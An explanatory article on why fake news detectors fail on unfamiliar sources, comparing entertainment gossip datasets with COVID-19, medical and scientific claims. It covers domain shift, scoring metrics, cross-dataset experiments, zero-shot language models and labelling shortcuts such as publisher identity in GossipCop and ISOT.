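# Why fake news detectors fail on new sources: entertainment fact-checks compared with scientific and medical claims

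## What fake news detectors do and what domain shift means

Fake news detection means automatically deciding whether a news article, social media post or single claim is true. Most research treats it as text classification. Researchers collect items that fact-checkers or annotators have already marked real or fake, train a model on some of them, and measure how often it labels the rest correctly. Models often score well on this in-domain test, but their scores often fall on text from elsewhere. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on 10 public datasets in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* and found that models trained on labelled news performed well in-domain but poorly on text from elsewhere.

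One common-sense explanation is that some subjects are harder to check than others. Celebrity gossip depends on private facts, whereas anyone can look up the published research behind a medical claim, so detectors should do worse on entertainment than on science. Whether this is right depends on the kind of detector and on what changes from one source of text to the next.

### The kinds of detector

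An article classifier takes in only the text of an article or post and outputs a label, real or fake, usually with a probability. The simplest version counts the words, gives rare words more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF), and learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points towards "fake". Newer versions start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or DeBERTa and continue its training on labelled news. The features need not relate to the events in the story. Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, built a dataset of gossip articles called Celebrity. They tried several sets of features on it, including word pairs, readability scores and sentence structure, and got the best result from eleven counts of punctuation marks.

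A claim verifier takes a checkable statement and a collection of documents, and outputs a verdict with the evidence for it. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and writing a justification. Evidence retrieval and verdict prediction are the core, and together they are often called retrieve-then-verify. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the *K* documents in a corpus *D* most relevant to a claim *c*, then predicts from *c* and those documents one of three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient.

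Retrieval usually narrows a large collection of documents in stages. In the baseline system for *ClimateCheck 2026*, a competition on checking climate claims (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026), a keyword search picks 1,500 scientific abstracts for each claim. A model that compares meanings reorders them, a slower model that processes claim and abstract together reorders the best 150, and the top five go to the verdict stage. There, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another labels each claim-abstract pair. If retrieval drops the decisive abstract at any point, the verdict stage cannot recover it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out that the procedure also assumes that the evidence is factual. A verdict of "supported" therefore means that the retrieved documents support the claim, and it is reliable only if those documents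 are.

The remaining option is to give a large language model the article or claim and ask it to answer "real" or "fake". The model sometimes gives reasons too. The method is called zero-shot if the model has not been trained on labelled examples of the task and the prompt contains none. It needs no dataset or search engine, but the model can draw only on what it absorbed from its training text. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results on real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset with four possible verdicts because it adds one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of the claims without evidence, and for 72.4% inside InFact, a system that supplies web documents. GPT-4o is an old model, and InFact differs from a bare prompt in more than its evidence, so the gap is a rough guide to what retrieval adds. According to Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023),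 in *AVeriTeC*, 61.0% of the claims in that test are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have done better than GPT-4o did without evidence.

A language model can also serve as the verdict stage of a claim verifier. The two methods differ in whether they use retrieved evidence, so a chatbot that searches the web before it answers counts as a claim verifier here.

### Two claims, and what could settle them

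Suppose a gossip site runs an invented claim, "the actor and his wife have separated", under an excited headline and quotes an insider. A wellness blog runs another invented claim, "this vitamin cures COVID-19", in much the same tone.

An article classifier may well label both fake, because both resemble the fakes in its training data. It would give the gossip story the same label even if the couple had separated that morning. It has the same problem with the vitamin claim. A sober paragraph saying that the vitamin cures COVID-19 differs by only a word or two from one saying that it does not, so a model that relies on style has little to tell them apart.

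A language model asked directly has more relevant information about the vitamin, because its training text probably includes a lot about supposed COVID-19 cures. It may have no information about the actor after the wedding, in which case its answer is a guess about how often such rumours are true.

A claim verifier needs evidence it can retrieve. A joint statement from the couple would settle the matter, and a divorce petition would come close. But a couple can separate without filing anything, and a publicist's denial is weak evidence because it may come whether or not the rumour is true. The proper verdict on the actor's marriage is therefore usually "insufficient evidence". The Celebrity dataset contains a pair of articles about a similar rumour. The one labelled legitimate relies on a family source who denies the trouble. The one labelled fake cites an insider who confirms it, but also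 prints a flat denial from the wife's representatives. A system that retrieved both would find unnamed sources on each side. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concede that they could not verify with certainty that everything in their legitimate articles was true.

Researchers can test the vitamin claim and publish their results, so a verifier can search for clinical trials, and a reader who doubts its verdict can check the same papers. But one paper rarely settles the question. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced scientific claim verification as a task and tried their system on claims about COVID-19. For the claim that patients had responded well to lopinavir/ritonavir, an antiviral combination, the system found one abstract in support and another against. They argue that labeling a claim true or false overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so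 they label only the relation between a claim and a single abstract. Mao, Zhao and Fang (2024), in *Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management*, observe that even experts know little about a disease early in an outbreak. In the first weeks of 2020, a verifier would have found no trial of any vitamin against COVID-19, so "insufficient evidence" would have been the proper verdict for the vitamin claim too.

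Entertainment and medical claims differ, though less neatly than the labels "private" and "checkable" suggest. If a medical claim hasn't been tested, researchers can run a trial, but nobody can make a celebrity couple talk about their relationship. An article classifier retrieves no outside evidence, so it cannot benefit from this difference.

### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in the research on entertainment, politics, health and science. Four of them mainly serve article classifiers:

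- GossipCop holds 5,323 fake and 16,817 real entertainment stories. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, took the fakes from a gossip-checking website and the real ones from E! Online.
- PolitiFact, from the same repository, holds 432 fake and 624 real political news articles, with labels from the fact-checking site of that name.
- Celebrity pairs legitimate and fake articles about public figures, with 250 of each in the version that Dell’Oglio and colleagues use.
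- Infodemic is a set of 10,700 English posts and articles about COVID-19, which Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, gathered from fact-checkers, social media and official accounts.

The other four pair claims with evidence or explanations:

- SciFact has 1,409 expert-written biomedical claims and a corpus of 5,183 abstracts to check them against.
- PubHealth has 11,832 health claims, which Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, label true, false, mixture or unproven, each with a journalist's explanation.
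- ClimateCheck links 958 climate claims from social media to scientific abstracts, in 4,927 labelled pairs.
- AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, with evidence from the web in the form of questions and answers.

### What a domain is

The trouble detectors have with new sources is usually called domain shift, meaning any difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls the word "domain" overloaded, because researchers mostly use it for text that shares a topic or genre, while style, medium, purpose and the writers' demographics vary along with these. Dell’Oglio and colleagues treat each dataset as one domain. They acknowledge that this combines topic, genre, publisher, period and labelling rule, and that their experiments cannot show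 which of these causes a drop in performance.

A domain shift can involve several changes at once, as the Celebrity and Infodemic datasets show. Celebrity consists of magazine and tabloid articles from 2016 and 2017, most of them hundreds of words long, which the researchers sorted with the help of gossip-checking sites. Infodemic consists largely of social media posts from 2020, averaging 27 words. Its real items come from 14 sources such as the World Health Organization, and a human reader marked a tweet as real if it contained useful information on COVID-19. If a classifier trained on Celebrity does badly on Infodemic, the change of topic from gossip to medicine is one of at least five possible causes.

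Some researchers try to test different kinds of domain shift separately. *Yesterday's News* (2024) has separate tests for changes of topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. To test political bias, it trains detectors on publishers from one side and the centre, then tests them on publishers from the other side. Such tests remain less common than simply swapping datasets, and most comparisons between entertainment and science leave it unclear which change affected the detector's performance.

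### Covariate, concept and label shift

Statistics offers another way to divide up domain shift, by what changes in the data and not by what the text is about. Let *x* stand for the features of an item and *y* for its label. A domain is then a joint probability distribution, which factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The term p(x) is how often each kind of input appears, and p(y|x) is the chance that such an input is fake. Mao and colleagues use the factorisation p(x) p(y|x) to define covariate shift, in which p(x) changes, and concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes. Label shift is easier to describe if the same distribution is factored as p(y) p(x|y). The share of fakes, p(y), changes, but p(x|y) stays the same, so fakes and real items each look as they did before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls this prior probability shift and lists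 half a dozen other names for it.

Suppose the detector's only feature is whether a headline has an exclamation mark, and it labels headlines with one as fake and the rest as real. On the invented website that supplied the training data, half the headlines have an exclamation mark. Of the headlines with one, 80% are fake, compared with 20% of those without. The table shows how the detector performs on three other invented websites.

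| Website | Headlines with "!" | Fake among those with "!" | Fake among the rest | Fake overall | Detector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Label shift | 26% | 31% | 3% | 10% | 80% |

In the covariate-shift example, the website uses more exclamation marks, but their relationship to whether a story is fake is unchanged, so the detector is as accurate as before. Real detectors can lose accuracy under covariate shift because they have to estimate p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, from examples, and they estimate it badly where examples were few. Gossip stories rarely contain the word "antiviral", so a classifier trained on them gives the word a weight that is close to arbitrary.

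On the concept-shift website, honest writers and liars use exclamation marks equally often. Exclamation marks and fakes are each as common as in the training data, but they are no longer linked, so the detector does no better than chance. More unlabelled text from this website would not reveal the problem, because p(x) is unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that the link between exclamation marks and fakery differs between entertainment and COVID-19 news.

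On the label-shift website, only one article in ten is fake. Four fifths of the fakes still have the mark, as does one real article in five. But real articles are now so numerous that they supply most of the marked headlines, and a marked headline is fake only 31% of the time. González and colleagues stress that a change in p(y) also alters p(y|x), even though nothing about how fakes or real articles look has changed. The kinds of shift therefore overlap, and they differ in which part of the distribution stays fixed. A move between two real datasets may well involve all of them.

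### Scoring a detector

The label-shift website also shows why the share of right answers is a poor summary. The detector stays at 80% there while more than two thirds of its accusations are false. Researchers therefore report other scores, all of which come from the same four counts. Say that a better detector labels 100 articles, of which 20 are fake:

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real | Total |
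|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real articles | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Precision is the share of the detector's "fake" labels that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of fake articles it detects, 16 of 20, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 and stays low if either is low. The false-positive rate, which is the figure that matters to a publisher of accurate news, is the share of real articles the detector labels fake, 8 of 80, or 10%.

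An F1 score can also be calculated with "real" as the class to find. Precision is then 72 of 76 and recall 72 of 80, for an F1 of 0.92. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, here 0.83. For a claim verifier with three verdicts, it averages three scores. Macro-F1 is useful for exposing detectors that neglect the rarer class. A program that called all 100 articles real would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44. Usmanova and colleagues warn that on heavily unbalanced datasets, accuracy and macro-F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model. Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how many fakes the test set contains, so F1 scores from two datasets are not directly comparable.

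## How much accuracy detectors lose on a new source

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, who built the Celebrity dataset, also tested how a detector trained on it performs on other data. They made a second dataset, FakeNewsAMT, in which they controlled how the fakes were produced. They collected 240 mainstream news reports, 40 on each of six topics, and checked them by hand. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write a false version of each report on the same topic, at about the same length and in a journalist's style. In one pair, a games console costs $299 in the real report and $99 in the false one.

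A support vector machine, a standard classifier that gives each feature a weight, was trained on each dataset separately. Using all the features, it labelled 74% of FakeNewsAMT and 73% of Celebrity correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When it was trained on Celebrity and tested on FakeNewsAMT, accuracy fell to 56%. Training on FakeNewsAMT and testing on Celebrity gave 51%, with an F1 score for fakes of only 0.08. Celebrity had 100 fakes at the time, so the classifier found about four of them and labelled nearly everything else legitimate.

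The loss was much smaller for a classifier whose only features came from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and positive emotions. The classifier was 61% accurate on Celebrity after training on FakeNewsAMT, compared with 67% after training on Celebrity itself.

These figures come from the 2017 preprint. In the version that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published in 2018, the highest accuracy is 76% instead of 78%.

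### Does entertainment transfer worst?

FakeNewsAMT also allows a cleaner test, because its six topics share one method of producing fakes. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, with these accuracies:

| Topic left out | Readability scores only | LIWC only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| Technology | 90% | 62% | 80% |
| Education | 84% | 68% | 84% |
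| Entertainment | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| Business | 53% | 76% | 85% |
| Sports | 51% | 73% | 81% |

Entertainment's 30-point gap behind politics in the first column is weak evidence that entertainment is hard. Sports and business do worse still, even though a match result is about as easy to check as any fact in the news. Readability scores depend on things like sentence length and syllable counts, not on whether a fact is private. With all features, entertainment and politics tie for last place. Each topic has only 80 articles, so an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by nearly ten points either way, and most of the gaps in the last column could be chance.

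That column averages 80%, compared with 74% for the same features when all six topics were in the training data. Moving to a new topic therefore did not reduce accuracy as long as the same kind of worker had written the fakes to the same instructions. Moving to Celebrity reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. That move changed the subject but also replaced paid amateurs with tabloid writers and short excerpts with full articles (the fakes average 132 words in FakeNewsAMT and 399 in Celebrity).

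People didn't find gossip especially hard either. Two volunteers labelled both datasets from the text alone, having seen fewer than 5% of the stories before. They correctly labelled 80% and 77% of the Celebrity articles, compared with 71% and 70% of the FakeNewsAMT articles. Two readers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The same loss without any gossip

Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019), in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, ran similar tests on four datasets, none of them about celebrities: FakeNewsAMT, 20,800 political articles from the data-science site Kaggle, the short political statements in the LIAR dataset, and 182 stories from a Buzzfeed collection of viral fakes and real news. They described each text with 279 measures, such as parts of speech and readability, because in theory style carries over between topics better than vocabulary does.

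The best model on the Kaggle articles, an ensemble of decision trees, was right 97.7% of the time there, but only 62.8% of the time on LIAR, 48.3% on FakeNewsAMT and 35.2% on Buzzfeed. A program that always answered "fake" would have matched the LIAR result, because 63% of the LIAR statements used were fake. Half of the Buzzfeed stories are fake, so 35.2% is clearly worse than random guessing, which means that some of the cues that went with fakes in the Kaggle data went with real news in Buzzfeed. This reversal is an extreme form of concept shift, seen here in real data.

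Kaggle and LIAR are both about politics, so a shared subject did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, also report that detectors perform poorly on other datasets about the same subject, and they attribute this to training labels that depend on the publisher. In the one large exception to the losses that Janicka and colleagues found, a linear classifier trained on LIAR scored 63.6% on LIAR and 78.5% on Kaggle. The other three classifiers they trained on LIAR scored between 46% and 49% on Kaggle, so the exception may well be luck.

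### Twelve methods on ten datasets

By 2026 classifiers were much stronger, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested whether better language models had fixed the problem. Three of their 12 methods are TF-IDF classifiers, which rely on word counts. Three are neural networks trained from scratch, and two are the pretrained models BERT and DeBERTa. Another, MERMAID, is a network designed for unseen domains. The last three are general language models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B, prompted for a one-word answer.

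They tested these methods in four ways:

- In the in-domain test, they trained on 60% of a dataset, tuned the settings on 20% and tested on the last 20%.
- In the cross-dataset test, they trained on one whole dataset and tested on each of the other nine, which gives 90 pairs.
- In the mixed test, they trained on 100 fake and 100 real items from every dataset, 2,000 in all, and tested on the rest.
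- In the leave-one-dataset-out test, they trained on everything in nine datasets and tested on the tenth.

Only the last two tests included MERMAID, because it needs several domains to learn from. The general language models were not trained for any of the tests. They were given either no examples or six, three fake and three real.

In the cross-dataset test, the eight trained methods had median scores between 0.50 and 0.54. The best of them, DeBERTa, fell from a median of 0.87 in-domain to 0.54 across datasets. Its advantage over word counts almost disappeared, since logistic regression on TF-IDF features had a median of 0.52. These scores are labelled F1 in the tables, but the per-class results show that they equal accuracy, so 0.50 on a balanced dataset is no better than guessing.

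The leave-one-dataset-out test gives a detector a better chance because the detector can learn from many kinds of fake news. The next table compares DeBERTa's in-domain results on each dataset with its results when that dataset was left out of training. The last two columns are false-positive rates.

| Dataset | Content | Score in-domain | Score when left out | Real items labelled fake, in-domain | Real items labelled fake, when left out |
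|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Gossip articles | 0.82 | 0.65 | 14% | 52% |
| Infodemic | COVID-19 posts | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1% | 63% |
| PolitiFact | Political articles | 0.86 | 0.67 | 16% | 21% |
| Horne | Political articles, some satirical | 0.95 | 0.74 | 5% | 20% |
| FakeVsSatire | Political fakes and satire | 0.78 | 0.60 | 17% | 87% |
| ISOT | General news articles | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0% | 9% |
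| LIAR-PLUS | Short political statements | 0.63 | 0.45 | 31% | 95% |
| Fakes | Articles on the war in Syria | 0.47 | 0.51 | 73% | 63% |
| NDF | Articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 0.87 | 0.47 | 16% | 83% |
| Cidii | Articles and posts on Islamic issues | 0.97 | 0.44 | 2% | 95% |

Nine of the ten scores fall. The score on Fakes does not, because DeBERTa was already at chance on it. On Cidii, NDF and LIAR-PLUS, always answering "real" would have beaten the trained model.

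DeBERTa lost accuracy mostly by labelling real items as fake. When Infodemic was left out of training, the model still labelled 85% of that dataset's fakes correctly, compared with 96% in-domain, and on Celebrity it caught slightly more fakes than it had in-domain. But it labelled over half of Celebrity's real gossip stories and nearly two thirds of Infodemic's real COVID-19 posts as fake. The classifier that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity instead labelled almost every fake as real, so a detector can err heavily in either direction on unfamiliar text.

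One likely reason the model labels so many real items as fake is the make-up of its training data. Dell'Oglio and colleagues used every available item, and ISOT alone has 44,271. With Celebrity left out, ISOT, LIAR-PLUS and Infodemic supplied 95% of the training items, and the other six datasets supplied 5%. When left out of training, the four datasets that contain posts or short statements all have false-positive rates of 63% or more, while ISOT, PolitiFact and Horne, which consist of general or political news articles, have rates of 21% or less. DeBERTa may have learned to recognise real political news articles and to label other kinds of text as fake. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the datasets differ in length, source and subject at the same time.

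In the mixed test, 200 training items from each dataset were enough to avoid the loss. DeBERTa trained on 2,000 items in total and scored 0.83 on the rest of Celebrity and 0.89 on the rest of Infodemic. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, it trained on more than 60,000 items, none of them from the dataset it was tested on, and scored 0.65 on Celebrity and 0.60 on Infodemic.

### Gossip compared with COVID-19

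DeBERTa's accuracy fell 17 points on Celebrity's gossip articles and 37 points on Infodemic's COVID-19 posts when each dataset was left out of training. If entertainment were the harder subject for an article classifier, the larger drop should have been on Celebrity. Taking 0.50 as the accuracy of guessing, DeBERTa kept nearly half of its lead over guessing on Celebrity and about a fifth on Infodemic. Only the Fakes dataset had a clearly smaller drop than Celebrity.

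The size of the loss on Celebrity is uncertain because the in-domain test used only 100 of its articles. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues retrained DeBERTa from five different random starting points, its average in-domain score on Celebrity was 0.78, which would make the loss 13 points. The average on Infodemic stayed at 0.97.

It is less certain which dataset ends up with the lower score. Removing the two datasets with satire, about 1% of the training data, lowered DeBERTa's score on Celebrity to 0.56 and raised its score on Infodemic to 0.64, so a difference of a few points between two held-out datasets means little. Infodemic still had the larger loss, 33 points compared with 26 for Celebrity.

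This comparison reflects differences between datasets more than differences between subjects. Even a word-count classifier scores 0.93 on Infodemic when trained and tested on it, so there is a lot of accuracy to lose. Infodemic also consists of short posts, while most of the training data consists of longer articles. Celebrity is the only entertainment dataset in the comparison, because the texts of GossipCop, which is over 40 times as large, were not available when Dell'Oglio and colleagues downloaded their data.

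The paper also averages the cross-dataset scores by type of dataset, but it is inconsistent about what the columns represent. DeBERTa's highest average, 0.68, is in the Celebrity column. According to the caption, the columns are the datasets it was trained on, which would mean that training on gossip transfers best to other news. Parts of the text describe them as the datasets it was tested on, which would mean that gossip is the easiest type to classify after training on other news. The second reading is more likely, because the general language models' scores vary between columns just as they do between test sets. Neither reading suggests that gossip is unusually hard to transfer to or from.

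### Language models that skip the training

A general language model used zero-shot isn't trained on a labelled fake news dataset, so it can't overfit to one. On the full Celebrity dataset, which covers gossip, Llama3-8B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.82. On Infodemic, which covers COVID-19, they scored 0.78 and 0.83. All four scores are far above DeBERTa's scores when those datasets were left out of its training, and Qwen3-32B did about equally well on both topics.

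On the 100 articles in Celebrity's in-domain test, a DeBERTa trained on Celebrity scored 0.82, Qwen3-32B 0.81 and Llama3-8B 0.76. Llama3-8B's higher score of 0.86 was not measured on those 100 articles alone, so it does not show that Llama3-8B beats DeBERTa. On Infodemic's in-domain test, DeBERTa scored 0.97, compared with 0.78 for Llama3-8B and 0.84 for Qwen3-32B. The language models do not need training data from the source, but this is an advantage only where such data does not exist.

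Their errors also differ from DeBERTa's. Llama3-8B labelled only 2% of Infodemic's real posts as fake, but it missed 44% of the fakes. Qwen3-32B labelled 9% of the real posts as fake and missed 26% of the fakes. On a platform where most posts are accurate, the false-positive rates of 2% and 9% would matter more than the overall scores.

Examples from other datasets did not help much. In the cross-dataset test, Llama3-8B's median score fell from 0.75 with no examples to 0.71 with six from another dataset, and Qwen3-32B's barely changed.

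How far these results apply to fresh news depends on the models' training data. The Celebrity articles and the Infodemic posts are years older than either model, so that data may have included the datasets themselves, including their labels. It may also have included later coverage that confirmed or debunked the stories. Using such coverage is fair, but it would not help a detector judge a rumour that started this morning.

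Dell'Oglio and colleagues could not check for either kind, since they did not know what was in the training text. They argue that the effect is probably limited, because scores fell when the six examples came from another dataset. This is weak evidence, because the fall was small and unhelpful examples can lower a model's score whether or not the story was in its training text. The results on Fakes suggest a larger effect. Llama3-8B labelled practically every report on the Syrian war as real and scored 0.52, as one would expect of a model that does well on widely covered stories and has little information about individual attacks in Syria. Only a test on stories published after a model's training ended could separate judgment from memory, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues propose one for future work.

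All three models are also small enough to run on a good laptop, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 can handle the same articles. A larger model would probably score higher on these datasets, but it would also have memorized more of the old news, which would make its score harder to interpret.

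### Looking for falsehood inside the model

A language model may encode more about a claim than its answer shows. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a claim's verdict from the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces from a text. If those numbers contained a general signal of falsehood, a detector built on it should work on any dataset.

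They took each training claim and added a multiple-choice question asking whether it was true or false. They ran the text through the model twice, once with "true" already filled in as the answer and once with "false", and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Subtracting the average for "false" from the average for "true" gives a direction *v* in the space of activations. To judge a new claim, they ran it through the model without the question, measured how far its activation *h* extends along *v*, and gave the result to a small classifier. In symbols, the classifier receives

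z = (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is *v* scaled to length one. Everything in *z* that varies from claim to claim is the single number h · v̂, so the method bets that one direction is enough to separate true from false.

They tested the method on 11 models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters, using claims from AVeriTeC, LIAR and FACTors. FACTors collects claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. For each of the three sets, they used 200 claims to find the direction and train the classifier, and another 100 to test it. On LIAR and FACTors, the method beat prompting the same model in almost every case. On AVeriTeC, it did about as well as prompting.

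Barcelos and colleagues then applied the direction from one dataset to claims from another. Directions from AVeriTeC lost up to 20% of their accuracy on FACTors in relative terms, which would lower a score of 75% to 60%. On LIAR, the same directions gave mixed results, and accuracy rose slightly for some models. Between LIAR and FACTors, the losses were 5 to 10%. With 100 test claims, a loss of that size amounts to four to eight claims, too few to mean much for any one model, but it appeared across all three model families. They also report that larger models tend to lose less, but two of the worst losses they mention were in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the largest models they tested from those families.

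They attribute AVeriTeC's poor transfer to its labels, which depend on web evidence that is not in the claim itself, so a plausible claim can still be labeled refuted. AVeriTeC also has more refuted claims than the other two sets and covers a wider range of topics, so the labels are only one possible explanation. The relative losses are smaller than DeBERTa's 38% on Infodemic, but these detectors were less accurate to begin with, scoring between 52% and 79% in-domain.

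## What detectors learn from the way a dataset was labelled

Researchers who need thousands of labelled articles rarely check each one. They take verdicts from fact-checking sites, or count everything from a trusted publisher as real, so a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart without learning anything about truth. The GossipCop dataset is an example of this problem, and researchers still use it. *ISBC* (2026), a study of how to make numerical representations of text easier to interpret, uses 20,907 GossipCop headlines.

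### The making of GossipCop

The dataset is named after a website that rated entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Shu and colleagues counted every story with a score below 5 as fake. The website mainly showcased fakes, and almost 90% of its scores were below 5, so they were short of real stories. To get more, they downloaded articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site they considered trustworthy, and counted all of them as real.

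The website did not link to the articles it checked, so Shu and colleagues searched for the text of the fakes on Google and in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The website's headlines stated the correction rather than the rumour, so a program turned them into search queries. If a headline contained a quotation, the program searched for the names and the quoted words. For example, one headline reported that Jennifer Aniston and Brad Pitt were not "Just Married", and the program searched for "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". If there was no quotation, it deleted negative words such as "not" and searched for the rest.

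The fake label therefore comes from the website's verdict on a rumour, attached to whichever page the search found, while the real label comes from the publisher's reputation. People who reuse the data can easily miss this difference, because Shu and colleagues describe the labels as the work of journalists and domain experts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to label text, gives the same description for GossipCop and PolitiFact together. The description is accurate for PolitiFact, where journalists rated both the fake and the real stories, but in GossipCop it applies only to the fake articles, which are about a quarter of the total.

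A classifier could do well on GossipCop by recognising the publisher. The fake articles come from 209 publishers, including hollywoodlife.com and celebrityinsider.org, while the real ones come from a single publisher, E! Online, according to Shu and colleagues. A model that learned E! Online's house style and labelled everything else fake would get nearly every article right.

A detector could also rely on the kind of story. The website checked rumours, whereas the real class also contains ordinary news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) analyses 379 hard-news articles from that class alongside 1,421 pieces of gossip. Both cues are shortcuts: they predict the label in one dataset but don't indicate whether a story is true.

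### Which words mark each class

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, looked for shortcuts in FakeNewsNet, which combines GossipCop with the much smaller PolitiFact. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the headlines and listed the words with the most weight. For real news these were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". For fake news they were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelling of "Jennifer". Zhou and colleagues attributed this to fact-checkers choosing to examine mostly clickbait about celebrities. Reliable outlets mention celebrities less often and cover a wider range of subjects.

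The headline classifier was about 78% accurate, and a BERT-based model that also had the full article reached only 81%. Zhou and colleagues treat such a small gap as a warning sign, because a much stronger model with far more text should do much better if the task requires understanding. But about three quarters of FakeNewsNet is real, and they do not say whether they balanced the classes for this test. If they did not, a program that always answered "real" would score about 75%, so neither model learned much.

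Zhou and colleagues also found articles whose text cannot support the label. One, labelled unreliable, reports that celebrities sent messages of support after a truck attack killed eight people in New York. The article pairs each reaction with the celebrity's tweet, so a reader can check that the reaction is reported accurately. They suspect that the web search returned the wrong page.

They do not estimate how often this happened, but Torabi Asr and Taboada measured a similar error in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (2018). They read 312 of the pages that the fact-checking site Snopes links to when it discusses a claim. Of these, 145 spread the claim, 125 gave background, 38 were irrelevant or garbled, three were ambiguous, and one debunked the claim. Copying Snopes's verdict onto every linked page would therefore have mislabelled many accurate articles as false. The error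 rate for GossipCop's search may have been higher or lower.

The Celebrity dataset also has shortcuts. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) gave a classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and flagged the dataset if the classifier did far better than random guessing. Other researchers test claim verifiers in a similar way, by hiding the evidence. Six of the nine datasets of longer texts were flagged, including Celebrity and ISOT. FakeNewsAMT was not, probably because its paired real and false reports share most of their vocabulary.

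### Keeping publishers apart

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on recognising publishers by keeping each publisher's articles entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This is impossible with GossipCop if its real articles all come from E! Online, because one of the sets would contain no real articles. Zhou and colleagues ran the test on NELA-GT-2018, a collection of 713,000 articles from many news sites. Each article takes its site's label, which is based on the site's rating by Media Bias/Fact Check. The results below are for a balanced selection, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

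| Model and input | Articles split at random | Publishers kept apart | Split at random, with publishers' labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, headline only | 77% | 67% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, headline only | 85% | 70% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 97% | 80% | 95% |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues labelled publishers "reliable" or "unreliable" at random. RoBERTa still predicted the labels of 95% of the articles correctly, which it could do only by learning which publisher had which label. The fall from 97% to 80% suggests that it also memorised publishers when it was trained on the true labels.

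The 80% is an average over five ways of dividing the publishers, and individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Accuracy was higher on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. Some of what the model learned therefore carries over to new publishers. But the test labels are also publisher ratings, so the model may have learned how reputable newsrooms write rather than which stories are true.

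ISOT, the dataset on which DeBERTa scored 1.00, has an even stronger publisher shortcut, because all of its real articles come from the news agency Reuters. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the word "Reuters" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fakes. The subject field also separates the two classes perfectly, since no subject label occurs in both. In a random split, about 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

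Verma removed all three giveaways, and the F1 score of a word-count classifier fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words with the most weight still left the score at 0.93. The remaining signal is Reuters's house style, which is spread over too many words for simple cleaning to remove. When Verma tested the classifier on the political statements in LIAR, it did no better than always choosing the more common label.

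Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, keeping the share of fakes constant. DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, had scored higher than the word-count classifier on the random split, but on new subjects its F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the word-count classifier.

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on FakeNewsNet, where it was right 28.5% of the time. About a quarter of FakeNewsNet is fake, so the model must have labelled nearly everything fake, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise Reuters articles. This may also explain DeBERTa's many false alarms in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' leave-one-dataset-out test, where more than half of the training items came from ISOT.

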